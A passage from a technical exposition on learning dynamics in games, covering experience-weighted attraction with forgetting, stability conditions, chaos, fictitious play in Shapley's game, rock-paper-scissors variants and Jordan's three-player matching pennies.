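| Multiplicative weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | the step size η |
| Replicator dynamics | 0 | 1 | 1 | tends to 0 |
| Best response to the opponent's last strategy | 1 | any | 1 | infinite |
| Fictitious play (best response to the opponent's average play) | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Fictitious play with random errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | finite |
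| Reinforcement learning (only received payoffs count) | any | any | 0 | any |

Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of the data and used them to predict the rest. Players kept roughly 80% to 100% of their old attractions each round, which puts α between 0 and 0.2. The estimate of δ was about 0.5. The full rule generally did better than its special cases, but models in which players form beliefs about their opponents did better in some constant-sum games, the type that includes matching pennies.

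### Two equations for every game

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, revised their 2017 preprint and used experience-weighted attraction to classify learning in all two-by-two games. They make three simplifications in their basic case. The experience count N starts at its long-run value, which it usually reaches within a few rounds anyway. Players respond to each other's exact probabilities, and they give full weight to the payoffs of actions they didn't take (δ = 1). With a and b again standing for the log-odds of x and y, the whole rule becomes

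a′ = (1 − α)·a + η·m(y − y*) and b′ = (1 − α)·b + η·k(x − x*),

where η = β(1 − (1 − α)(1 − c)). When payoffs accumulate (c = 1), η is simply β. The only difference from multiplicative weights is the factor 1 − α.

Forgetting limits the log-odds. In matching pennies, a player's advantage from one action is never more than 2, so its log-odds can't stay above 2η/α. With η = α = 0.1, that limit is 2, and no probability can stay above about 0.88. Play therefore can't spiral out to the edge of the square, as it does without forgetting.

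The drawback is that a learner that forgets is not a no-regret learner. Suppose column always shows heads. Row's log-odds climb to 2 and stop, so row keeps showing tails 12% of the time and loses about 0.24 per round compared with always showing heads. The theorems about average play for no-regret learners therefore don't cover this rule.

### When the mixed equilibrium is stable

The stability calculation is the same as for the outward spiral, except that each round now also shrinks both log-odds by the factor 1 − α. In a cyclic game whose equilibrium is at x* = y* = 1/2, the eigenvalues are 1 − α ± iω, where ω is the turning rate. Their absolute value must not exceed 1, so the condition for stability is

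(1 − α)² + ω² ≤ 1.

Play near the equilibrium converges to it if (1 − α)² + ω² is below 1, or equivalently if ω < √(2α − α²), and spirals away if the sum is above 1. In matching pennies ω equals the step size η, so with α = 0.1, η must stay below √0.19, or about 0.436, for play to converge. At η = 0.4 the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 1.5% per round, and at η = 0.5 it grows by about 3%.

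At η = 0.5 the growth stops before play reaches the edge. Paths that start near the center spiral outward, paths that start far out spiral inward, and both settle on a loop where x swings between about 0.17 and 0.83 roughly every 14 rounds. This is a limit cycle, unlike the neutral orbits of replicator dynamics. Pangallo and colleagues found by simulation that such a cycle appears as soon as the equilibrium becomes unstable.

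When steps are small, ω² is tiny and the threshold is close to α = η²/2. With η = 0.1, a player needs to forget only about 0.5% of its accumulated payoff per round. If α and η shrink towards zero in a fixed proportion, the condition eventually holds, so replicator dynamics with any amount of forgetting converges in matching pennies.

The effect of memory reverses if the learner averages payoffs. At c = 0, a longer memory gives the latest payoff less weight, which reduces the effective step, and matching pennies is stable if α ≤ 2/(1 + β²). With β = 3, it is stable if players forget no more than 20% per round. For intermediate values of c, the equilibrium can be unstable because players forget too slowly or too quickly. With c = 0.25 and β = 1.2, it is stable only if α lies between about 0.07 and 0.74. Pangallo and colleagues show that α = c is always the most stabilizing value. This result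 is new in the 2022 version; the preprint compared only the two extremes.

### Where play settles

If the equilibrium is not at the center, forgetting also moves the point at which play can rest. Log-odds other than zero fade every round, so they stay constant only if new payoffs make up the loss:

α·a = η·m(y − y*) and α·b = η·k(x − x*).

In the general-sum cyclic game used earlier, with m = 11, k = −8, x* = 7/8 and y* = 4/11, setting α = η = 0.1 gives a resting point of x = 0.861 and y = 0.529. Row still plays almost its equilibrium strategy, but column's probability of action 1 is 53% instead of 36%. Row needs a steady advantage of about 1.8 per round to keep its probability of action 1 that high, which it gets only if column deviates from y*. The stability condition still applies, with the resting probabilities replacing x* and y* in the formula for ω. Since ω is 0.16, nearby play converges,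 though to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

The fixed point depends on the payoffs and on the ratio η/α, so doubling all payoffs has the same effect on its position as doubling η. When this ratio is small, players hardly respond to payoffs and choose each action about half the time in any game. When the ratio is large, the fixed points are close to the Nash equilibria.

### Games with a pure equilibrium

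In coordination and anticoordination games, m and k have the same sign, and the eigenvalues are the real numbers 1 − α ± ω. The mixed fixed point is stable if ω ≤ α. If ω > α, it is unstable and two new stable fixed points appear beside it. For example, suppose both players win 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they differ, with η = 0.1. At α = 0.2, both keep tossing fair coins. At α = 0.05, they settle at one of the two new fixed points, where both show heads with probability 0.98 or both with probability 0.02.

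Forgetting can also keep players from settling near the worse of two equilibria. If both players get 6 for matching on action 1, 1 for matching on action 2 and nothing for a mismatch, then both ways of matching are Nash equilibria. A stable fixed point near the worse one exists only if η is more than about 4.4 times α. Below that ratio, players who start near the worse equilibrium leave it and end up near the better one.

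For symmetric games, Pangallo and colleagues prove that at least one fixed point is stable in several limiting cases, and they find the same numerically for the cases in between. In practice, though, players in a coordination game who have a large step size and a long memory can jump together between the two mismatched outcomes, as in the traffic game, until one deviates by chance.

Dominance-solvable games also almost always have a stable fixed point. Instability requires m and k to have opposite signs and a dominant action that is barely better than the other. For example, if m = 4, k = −4, y* = −0.01 and x* = 0.5, row's dominant action can be better by as little as 0.04. When players forget everything each round (α = 1) and η = 10, the only fixed point is unstable, and row's probability of playing its dominant action keeps moving back and forth between about 0.60 and 0.76. With α = 0.1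 and η = 1, the fixed point is the same but stable.

### Simulated chaos

To look for chaos, Pangallo and colleagues simulated a game in which row receives −11.8 if both players choose action 1 and −1.8 if both choose action 2. Column receives the opposite amounts, and all other payoffs are zero. The game is therefore zero-sum, with m = −13.6, k = 13.6 and x* = y* = 9/68, or about 0.13. It is the same game as in the 2022 version, which gives only the combinations of payoffs that enter the equations. With β = 1 and c = 1, the rule is

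a′ = (1 − α)·a + 1.8 − 13.6y and b′ = (1 − α)·b − 1.8 + 13.6x.

Forgetting never stabilizes the fixed point, because ω is at least 1.56 there for every α, so (1 − α)² + ω² is always above 1.

The analysis used two standard tools to show what happens instead. A bifurcation diagram plots the values x visits in the long run against a parameter. A few points mean a repeating cycle, and a filled band means play never repeats. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby paths separate, and a positive value indicates Lyapunov chaos.

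| Parameters | Long-run play |
|---|---|
| β = 1, α from 0 to 0.2 | mostly chaotic |
| β = 1, α from 0.4 to 0.5 | short repeating cycles |
| α = 0.7, β below 0.5 | converges to the fixed point |
| α = 0.7, β from 0.5 to 0.8 | never repeats, but the exponent is almost zero |
| α = 0.7, β above 0.8 | alternates between chaotic bands and cycles |

The first two rows come from the appendix to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, the others from the preprint by Pangallo and colleagues. The stability condition predicts that the fixed point at α = 0.7 becomes unstable at β ≈ 0.54, which agrees with the diagram. Camerer and Ho estimated the same range of α from people as the chaotic range in the first row. But β depends on the units of the payoffs, and δ was about 0.5 in their data instead of 1, so the match doesn't show that people play chaotically.

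A positive exponent is stronger evidence of chaos here than the expansion of areas is in matching pennies without forgetting, where paths separate more slowly as play drifts to the edge. When α is above 0, the log-odds in this game can't stay more than 11.8/α from zero in either direction. Paths that keep separating within a bounded region must also fold back towards each other, which makes chaotic play irregular.

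The simulations show chaos over a larger range of payoffs when one action has a built-in advantage, until the advantage is so large that the action becomes dominant and play converges. A longer memory also widens the chaotic range. A short run with α = 0.2, β = 1 and both players starting at 1/2 suggests why an off-center equilibrium matters. Row's payoffs can raise its log-odds by at most 1.8 in a round but can lower them by as much as 11.8, and these limits are reversed for column. Row therefore spends most of its time slowly recovering from a few sharp falls. It plays action 1 more than half the time only in rounds 11 and 12, 26 and 27, and 40 and 41. Each time, column's log-odds jump, but to different peaks of 14.7, 10.1 and 14.5. The size of each jump depends on exactly where row's log-odds are when they cross zero, so small differences in timing can become large differences in the next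 cycle.

Average play in this run is not at the equilibrium either. From round 11 to round 39, the column player plays action 1 with an average probability of 0.37, almost three times its equilibrium value of 0.13. The usual argument that bounded log-odds force the average to y* fails because forgetting adds a term. The long-run average of m(y − y*) equals α/η times the row player's average log-odds, which is strongly negative here.

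These results are numerical. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) reviews earlier simulations of experience-weighted attraction and other rules, and notes that none implies chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. However, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* that chaos occurs for forgetful drivers in the two-road traffic game.

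### Unequal payoffs

Because ω contains √|mk|, stability depends on the product of the two players' stakes. If the column player's stakes in matching pennies are four times the row player's, the game is no longer zero-sum, √|mk| doubles, and the largest stable step at α = 0.1 falls from 0.436 to 0.218. Doubling both players' stakes would have the same effect.

The paths differ because the player with more at stake reacts more strongly and plays closer to pure strategies. Near the equilibrium in this example, column's log-odds swing twice as widely as row's. In their appendix, Pangallo and colleagues give a cyclic game with an off-center equilibrium in which large payoffs for just one player make the fixed point unstable. Otherwise, they find that games with unequal payoffs behave much like equal-payoff games of the same class.

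### How common each class is

In their preprint, Pangallo and colleagues ask how the one-in-eight share of cyclic games changes if the two players' payoffs for the same outcome are correlated. They draw payoffs from a normal distribution with a correlation Γ, which runs from −1 (zero-sum games) through 0 (independent payoffs) to 1 (identical payoffs). They report the trend from 10,000 random games. The exact shares follow from the probability that four correlated normal variables have given signs:

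| Correlation Γ | Cyclic | Coordination or anticoordination | Dominance-solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 5% | 74% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% | 74% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

Learning can fail to settle more often when the players' interests are more opposed, but two thirds of zero-sum games still have a pure equilibrium. Apart from rare borderline cases, the share of games with chaotic play must be smaller than the share of cyclic games, because play in many cyclic games settles or repeats.

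This makes two-by-two games less prone to cycles and chaos than large ones. In Galla and Farmer's *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), two players use the same rule in random games with many actions, and limit cycles and chaos appear across ranges of parameters when payoffs are negatively correlated and players have long memories. Pangallo and colleagues conjecture that additional actions destabilize the fixed points, but they did not test this. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) applies the rule to games with more than two players.

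### Players who see single actions

In the preprint, players sample T actions from their strategies before each update, so a large T approximates learning from exact probabilities and T = 1 means learning from a single observed action. As T falls from 1,000 to 1, the diagrams blur and the narrow alternating bands of chaos and regular cycles disappear. In the chaotic game with β = 1, the largest Lyapunov exponent at T = 1 is still positive for α between 0 and 0.3. Above α = 0.6, players remember so little that play visits only a few points. At α = 1, for example, row's probability of action 1 is about 0 if column has just played action 1 and about 0.86 otherwise.

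Sampling noise matters least when strategies are nearly pure, because the sampled actions then rarely vary. Chaotic play spends much of its time near the edges of the square, so it looks similar with and without sampling. If the exact rule converges to a fixed point well inside the square, sampled play keeps fluctuating around that point. In coordination games, a lucky run of sampled actions can move players from the poor equilibrium to the good one, but only in the early rounds, before their strategies become nearly pure.

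The preprint also contains a testable prediction that the 2022 version omits. If players randomize around a stable fixed point in a cyclic game, their successive moves should be uncorrelated. If they are cycling or chaotic, a player's move should help to predict its later moves, and this autocorrelation should fade slowly. In the simulations at α = 0.2, the contrast is clear between β = 0.1, where the fixed point is stable, and β = 1. The test is less clear near the threshold. In matching pennies with α = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the equilibrium is stable, but a disturbance takes about 45 rounds to halve and circles the equilibrium about every 15 rounds. Chance runs of heads would keep setting off such cycles, so moves would be correlated even though the equilibrium is stable.

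Giving less weight (δ < 1) to payoffs from actions not taken has a larger effect, which the 2022 version analyzes in detail for players with perfect memory (α = 0). A pure outcome is then stable if each player's payoff exceeds δ times what the other action would have earned. For example, if mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma earns each player 2 and cheating on a cooperator earns 3, cooperation is stable for δ below 2/3. Play can also settle on a pure outcome in cyclic games. Suppose both players in matching pennies receive an extra 3 per round, so that the winner gets 4 and the loser 2. The bonus doesn't affect a learner with δ = 1, but for δ below 1/2, all four pure outcomes are stable. The loser can then keep losing because it underestimates what switching would earn.

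## Rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game: what a third action adds

In a two-by-two cyclic game, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the mixed equilibrium, and chaos occurs only in discrete time. When each player has a third action, average play can cycle forever, and replicator dynamics can be chaotic even in continuous time.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. Each player takes the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as its beliefs and best-responds to them. This is follow-the-regularized-leader without the penalty, so the action with the highest total payoff so far gets all the probability.

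In matching pennies, the actions keep cycling but the beliefs converge. Suppose the players update continuously. Column switches whenever row's counts of heads and tails are equal. If row switches c units of time later, one count is ahead by c, so the counts take another c units to become equal again. Every pair of actions therefore lasts c units. The gap between the counts never exceeds c while the total time grows, so the frequencies approach 1/2 with an error proportional to 1/t. If the players instead update in separate rounds, ties make each pair of actions last slightly longer than the one before, and the error shrinks like 1/√t.

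Miyasawa proved in 1961 that beliefs converge to equilibrium in two-by-two games. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that his proof assumes a specific rule for breaking ties. Without that rule, fictitious play can fail to converge, as Monderer and Sela showed in 1996 with a two-by-two game. This happens only in degenerate games. For example, suppose row gets 0 whatever happens, and column wins 1 by matching row's coin. Every choice is then a best response for row, so row may switch sides each time the total number of rounds has doubled. Row's frequency of heads then swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and column's does the same with a delay, so the beliefs never converge.

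Giving only one player a third action changes little. Berger proved that beliefs converge in every non-degenerate game where one player has two actions and the other has any number. In these games, almost every path ends at a pure equilibrium or in a four-step cycle like the one in matching pennies, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*.

Beliefs also converge in zero-sum games of any size, as Robinson proved in 1951, but the speed depends on the game. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always falls at least as fast as 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in 2014 for ties broken by an adversary, using n-by-n games in which the error falls only like t^(−1/n). In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Wang constructs a 10-by-10 game in which the error falls no faster than t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step.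 *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that without ties the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Shapley's six-step cycle

If both players have three actions and the game is not zero-sum, the beliefs may never converge. Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, which appeared in print in 1964, gave this example, with row's payoff first:

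| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins by matching column. Column wins by playing 3 against 1, 2 against 3, and 1 against 2. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players start with action 1 and keep their current action when there is a tie. Play then goes through these runs:

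| Run | Row, column | Rounds | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | column, to 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | row, to 3 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 4 | column, to 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 7 | row, to 2 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 12 | column, to 1 |
| 6 | 2, 1 | 19 | row, to 1 |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 29 | column, to 3 |
| 8 | 1, 3 | 44 | row, to 3 |

The loser of each run switches, but only after the opponent's current action has become the opponent's most frequent one. Ignoring ties, we can see why the runs lengthen by starting at run 7, when row has just switched from 2 to 1 because column has played 1 and 2 equally often. If run 7 has length a, column's count of 1 is a ahead of its count of 2 when the run ends. In run 8 column plays 3, and row switches to 3 as soon as column's count of 3 has caught up with its count of 1. At that point 3 is also a ahead of 2. Run 9, of length c, increases that lead to a + c. Column then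 switches to 2, and row follows only when 2 has caught up with 3, so run 10 lasts a + c.

By symmetry, every run is as long as the previous run plus the run three before it. In the table, ties add another three rounds to each run from run 5 on. The ratio θ between the lengths of successive runs therefore tends to the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1, about 1.466. A full cycle of six runs takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before.

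Because of this constant factor, each run makes up about 32% of all rounds played by the time it ends. That is enough to keep the frequencies from settling, so each action's frequency keeps swinging between about 0.13 and 0.59. Matching pennies has no third action whose count can lag behind, so only ties lengthen the next run.

Shapley also proved this for a class of payoffs. He assumed that each player strictly ranks its three replies to every opposing action, with payoffs a > b > c. From one cycle to the next, the runs then grow by at least a factor equal to the product of six ratios (a − c)/(a − b), one for each opposing action that each player faces. Each ratio exceeds 1 because b > c, so the runs grow however the players break ties. In the numerical example b and c are equal, so the product is exactly 1 and proving growth requires the finer calculation above. The proof also works in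 continuous time.

Shapley's cycle is an early example of a result that Krishna and Sjöström later proved for cycles of more than four steps in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*. Smoother learning rules also approach this cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that a cycle of pure action pairs is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under replicator dynamics. Such a cycle is always stable if the only profitable switch from each pair leads to the next, as in Shapley's game with strict rankings. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer had already shown that the time average of replicator dynamics in Shapley's game approaches the same six-sided loop as the beliefs in fictitious play. Replicator dynamics has vanishing average regret, so a no-regret rule can fail to converge in this game even on average.

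### The regret of fictitious play

Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. It is deterministic, so if row uses it in matching pennies, a column player who knows the rule can show the opposite side every time. Row then loses 1 per round, while the better of its two fixed actions would have at least broken even, so row's average regret is at least 1.

Two players who both use fictitious play can also have high regret. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) gives an example in which the maximal regret never falls below √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59 per round. The same number arises in a game where the players get nothing if their actions differ. If both play action 1, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets √2. If both play action 2, the row player gets √2 and the column player gets 1.

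Row prefers action 1 once column has played it more than 58.6% of the time, and column prefers action 1 once row has played it more than 41.4% of the time. If the players have mismatched in every round so far, the frequencies with which they have played action 1 add up to 100%, so exactly one of them prefers action 1 and they mismatch again. Their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium, where each would earn 0.59 per round, but they earn nothing in every round. Convergence of each player's frequencies is therefore little evidence of how well the players coordinate.

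In continuous time this problem disappears. The player is always using the best fixed action so far, so the player's total payoff and that action's total payoff rise at the same rate. Total regret stays constant, and average regret falls towards zero. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) finds that continuous-time play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria and in many games earns a higher payoff than the Nash equilibrium.

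In Shapley's game, exactly one player wins in every round of the cycle, so the players' average payoffs add up to 1. In the long run, each average moves between 0.41 and 0.59, well above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. Even when play proceeds in discrete rounds, each player's total regret grows by only one unit each time that player switches actions, and switches become rarer. After the first 12 runs, or 641 rounds, each player's total regret is 6.

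In zero-sum games, a learning rule can also have low regret without guaranteeing it against other opponents. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that fictitious play has total regret of at most order √T in rock-paper-scissors games with any number of actions, when both players start the same way.

### Chaotic fictitious play

Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, vary Shapley's game with one parameter, β, and track the players' beliefs in continuous time. Row receives β at the three action pairs where both players get zero in Shapley's game, and column receives −β wherever row wins. Setting β = 0 gives Shapley's game.

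| β | Typical long-run play |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0.618 | Shapley's six-step cycle |
| 0.618 | beliefs converge, but the actions follow no cycle |
| 0.618 to 0.915 | erratic switching |
| 0.915 to 1 | another six-step cycle, in which both players try to stay one step ahead |

At the first critical value, (√5 − 1)/2, the game becomes a rescaled zero-sum game. The beliefs then converge, as Robinson's theorem implies, but the players switch actions in an irregular order. Above this value the beliefs no longer converge, and players switch back and forth many times between the same actions. In *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, van Strien and Sparrow (2009) prove that both periodic and chaotic behavior occur in an open set of games, so small changes in the payoffs don't remove them.

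### Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties

Fictitious play jumps from one pure action to another, which might seem to explain its erratic behavior. Replicator dynamics changes smoothly and can still be chaotic with three actions. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors with a payoff for ties. Row's payoffs are:

| | Column plays rock | Column plays paper | Column plays scissors |
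|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays rock | ε | −1 | 1 |
| Row plays paper | 1 | ε | −1 |
| Row plays scissors | −1 | 1 | ε |

Row's tie payoff ε lies between −1 and 1. Column's payoffs have the same form but with their own tie payoff, and the game is zero-sum if column's tie payoff is −ε. Sato and colleagues suggest the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. A positive ε means viewers prefer row's program when both show the same type.

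Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be row's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be column's, and let v be row's average payoff. In the zero-sum case the replicator equations are

dx₁/dt = x₁(εy₁ − y₂ + y₃ − v) and dy₁/dt = y₁(−εx₁ − x₂ + x₃ + v)

dx₂/dt = x₂(y₁ + εy₂ − y₃ − v) and dy₂/dt = y₂(x₁ − εx₂ − x₃ + v)

dx₃/dt = x₃(−y₁ + y₂ + εy₃ − v) and dy₃/dt = y₃(−x₁ + x₂ − εx₃ + v).

Each player's probabilities add up to 1, so four of the six variables are free.

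Each probability's logarithm changes at the rate given by its bracket. Row's three brackets add up to ε − 3v and column's to −ε + 3v, so the sum of all six logarithms never changes. Therefore

x₁x₂x₃ · y₁y₂y₃ stays constant.

In rock-paper-scissors, the product of all six probabilities stays constant, as the corresponding product does in matching pennies. It is largest at the equilibrium, where each probability is 1/3, so play that starts anywhere else can neither reach the equilibrium nor drift to the edge.

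Sato and colleagues simulated 25 starting points for each of three values of ε. Column always started at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and row at 0.5 for rock, with paper ranging from 0.01 to 0.25. They reported the largest Lyapunov exponent, per unit of time, for the first five:

| Row's starting probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0490 | 0.0616 |
| 0.02 | 0.0014 | 0.0353 | 0.0350 |
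| 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0281 |
| 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0121 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

At ε = 0 the true exponent is zero, so the first column shows the size of the numerical error. Three of the five paths are chaotic at ε = 0.25 and four at ε = 0.5. At the highest exponent, a tiny difference between two starting points doubles about every 11 units of time, which is roughly how long a small lap around the equilibrium takes. Chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that in practice nobody could tell which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce.

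The evidence for chaos is numerical, but the Lyapunov exponents are far larger than the error. Unlike the chaos on the two roads, this chaos leaves the players' average payoffs equal to those at the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* also draws this contrast. Payoffs at any given moment can still differ from those at the equilibrium, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

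If the two tie payoffs don't sum to zero, the product is no longer constant. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to that sum times (1 − 3p), where p is the probability of a tie. If the sum is negative, players tend to learn to avoid ties, so p falls below 1/3. If it is positive, they tend to tie more often, so p rises above 1/3. In both cases the product shrinks and play drifts towards the edge.

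In simulations with tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, play moves from rock to paper to scissors, staying at each for steadily longer. With tie payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05, the stays also lengthen on average, but their lengths vary irregularly.

### Why two actions each are not enough

When two players have n actions each, their strategies have 2(n − 1) free probabilities in total. With two actions each, the state is a point in the plane, where the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos. With three actions each, the state has four dimensions, and the conserved quantity confines each path to a three-dimensional surface.

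Three dimensions allow chaos but don't guarantee it. In simulations by Sato and colleagues at ε = 0, each path appears to wind around a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface, which means that a quantity besides the product also stays constant. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors therefore produces no chaos between two players. When ε moves away from 0, some of these surfaces break up, and the paths that followed them wander through a larger region. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) finds that even the ordinary game can produce chaotic paths when more players interact on a network.

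### Random games with 50 actions

Shapley's game and the tie payoffs were chosen by hand, so they can't show whether chaos is typical of larger games. Galla and Farmer tested this in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* by drawing all payoffs at random. Each player had 50 actions, so the learning dynamics had 98 dimensions. The players used experience-weighted attraction with memory loss α and a choice intensity β of 0.01. The payoff correlation Γ ranged from −1 (zero-sum) to 0.

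Strategies usually converged when the game was nearly zero-sum and players forgot quickly, but usually not when payoffs were nearly independent and memories were long. The chaotic attractors had the highest dimension at Γ ≈ −0.6 with almost no forgetting, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In the most complex case, an action's probability could fall to 10⁻⁷² before suddenly rising again. The players' total payoff also changed in bursts separated by calm periods, much like prices in financial markets.

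Galla and Farmer also calculated the boundary between convergence and instability, using methods from statistical physics. The calculation assumes infinitely many actions and continuous time. For a given Γ, the boundary then depends only on the ratio α/β, just as the position of the resting point in a two-by-two game depends only on η/α. The calculated boundary agrees well with simulations of games with 50 actions, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular game.

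They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because high-dimensional chaos leaves too little data to predict the opponent. They tested only one learning rule, so the conjecture goes well beyond their results. Adding players makes convergence rarer. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* calculates that, when players have many actions, the range of parameters with a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

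### Games that imitate other systems

Even these random games don't show the full range of possible behavior. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that replicator dynamics can imitate almost any smooth system of differential equations. For any such system on a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, any margin of error and any finite length of time, there is a two-player game in which play follows the system within that margin for that long, after a smooth change of coordinates. The theorem doesn't limit how many actions the game may need.

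The construction has three steps:

1. Replace the equations with polynomials that are close enough to them.
2. Rewrite the polynomials as a model of competing populations, and add a population for each distinct product of variables. Every growth rate then becomes a simple sum.
3. Convert the population model into replicator dynamics with one more action than there are populations.

The Lorenz system, a three-variable weather model and the best-known example of chaos, is already polynomial, so it needs no approximation. It becomes a game with 11 actions per player, in which average regret tends to zero while play moves along the system's butterfly-shaped attractor.

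The theorem requires both players to have the same payoff matrix and start with the same strategy, so it effectively describes a single population. The two-player traffic map has the same restriction, and a tiny difference between its players grew until it destroyed the pattern. The theorem doesn't cover what happens in these larger games if the players start with slightly different strategies.

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) uses the same method to build a game that can simulate any computer program. It starts from a polynomial system of degree 58 in 18 variables, which other mathematicians had designed for this purpose. The starting strategy encodes the program and its input, and play enters a certain region if and only if the program halts with a certain output. The game needs at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions per player. Andrade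 and colleagues think this bound is probably far too high, but nobody has shown how small such a game can be.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide, for every starting point and target region in this game, whether play will ever reach the region. Andrade and colleagues conclude that whether learners converge to an equilibrium is also undecidable in general, because it is a special case of reaching a region. This conclusion needs a further argument, since a special case can be easier than the general problem. The theorem also leaves open whether convergence is easy to decide in any particular small game.

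These results are for continuous time. Multiplicative weights with a small enough step approximates replicator dynamics for a limited time, so it can simulate any program whose outcome is known to be settled within a fixed number of steps. But the bound on the approximation error grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and a program without such a limit may need the approximation to hold forever. Andrade and colleagues therefore left open whether multiplicative weights can simulate every program.

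## Three-player matching pennies: why no simple rule settles in every game

Average play cycles forever in Shapley's game, which gives two players a third action. It also cycles forever when matching pennies has a third player, and with only two actions each, the calculations are short enough to do by hand. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell used the three-player game to show that a large class of learning rules, including all the smooth ones covered so far, must fail in some games.

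### Jordan's game

James Jordan introduced the game in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each gets 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise.

If all three show the same side, everyone gets 0. In each of the other six outcomes, exactly one player matches its neighbor and the other two win. Someone can therefore always gain by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. An equilibrium also can't have one player playing a pure strategy while the others mix. If player 2 always shows heads, player 1 must always show tails, so player 3 must always show heads, which makes all three pure. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads with probability 1/2 and earns 1/2 on average.

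Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of heads. Player 1's advantage from heads is (1 − x₂) − x₂ = 1 − 2x₂, so the replicator equations are

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂)

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂)(1 − 2x₃)

dx₃/dt = x₃(1 − x₃)(1 − 2x₁).

### Why the equilibrium repels

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the distances of the three probabilities from 1/2. Near the equilibrium x(1 − x) is about 1/4, so

du₁/dt = −u₂/2, du₂/dt = −u₃/2 and du₃/dt = −u₁/2.

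If all three distances grow at a common rate s, then s·u₁ = −u₂/2, and likewise for the others. Multiplying the three equations gives

s³ = −1/8.

One solution, s = −1/2, describes players with identical strategies, who move back to 1/2 together. The other two are s = 1/4 ± i√3/4. Because their real part is positive, any difference between the players grows by a factor of e^(1/4) per unit of time, while the imaginary part makes play rotate. The difference doubles every 2.8 units of time and grows 38-fold over a full turn, which takes 14.5 units.

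For two-player matching pennies, the same calculation gives s² = −1. The solutions, ±i, have zero real part, so play follows neutral loops. At least one cube root of any nonzero number lies in the right half of the complex plane, so a ring of three has no neutral case of this kind. A smaller step size doesn't remove the instability, because it is already present in continuous time.

### The cycle that attracts play

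Suppose the players show heads, heads and tails (HHT). Player 1 matches player 2 and switches, which gives THT. Now player 3 matches player 1 and switches, which gives THH, and then player 2 switches. The full cycle is

HHT → THT → THH → TTH → HTH → HTT → HHT.

From HHH or TTT, any single switch leads into this cycle, and no profitable switch leads out of it.

Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved that play approaches the six-step cycle unless all three players start with the same strategy. The product x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂(1 − x₂)·x₃(1 − x₃), which is like the one that stays constant in matching pennies, tracks this approach. Its logarithm changes at the rate 3 − 2W, where W is the three players' total expected payoff, so the product shrinks whenever the players together earn more than their equilibrium total of 1.5.

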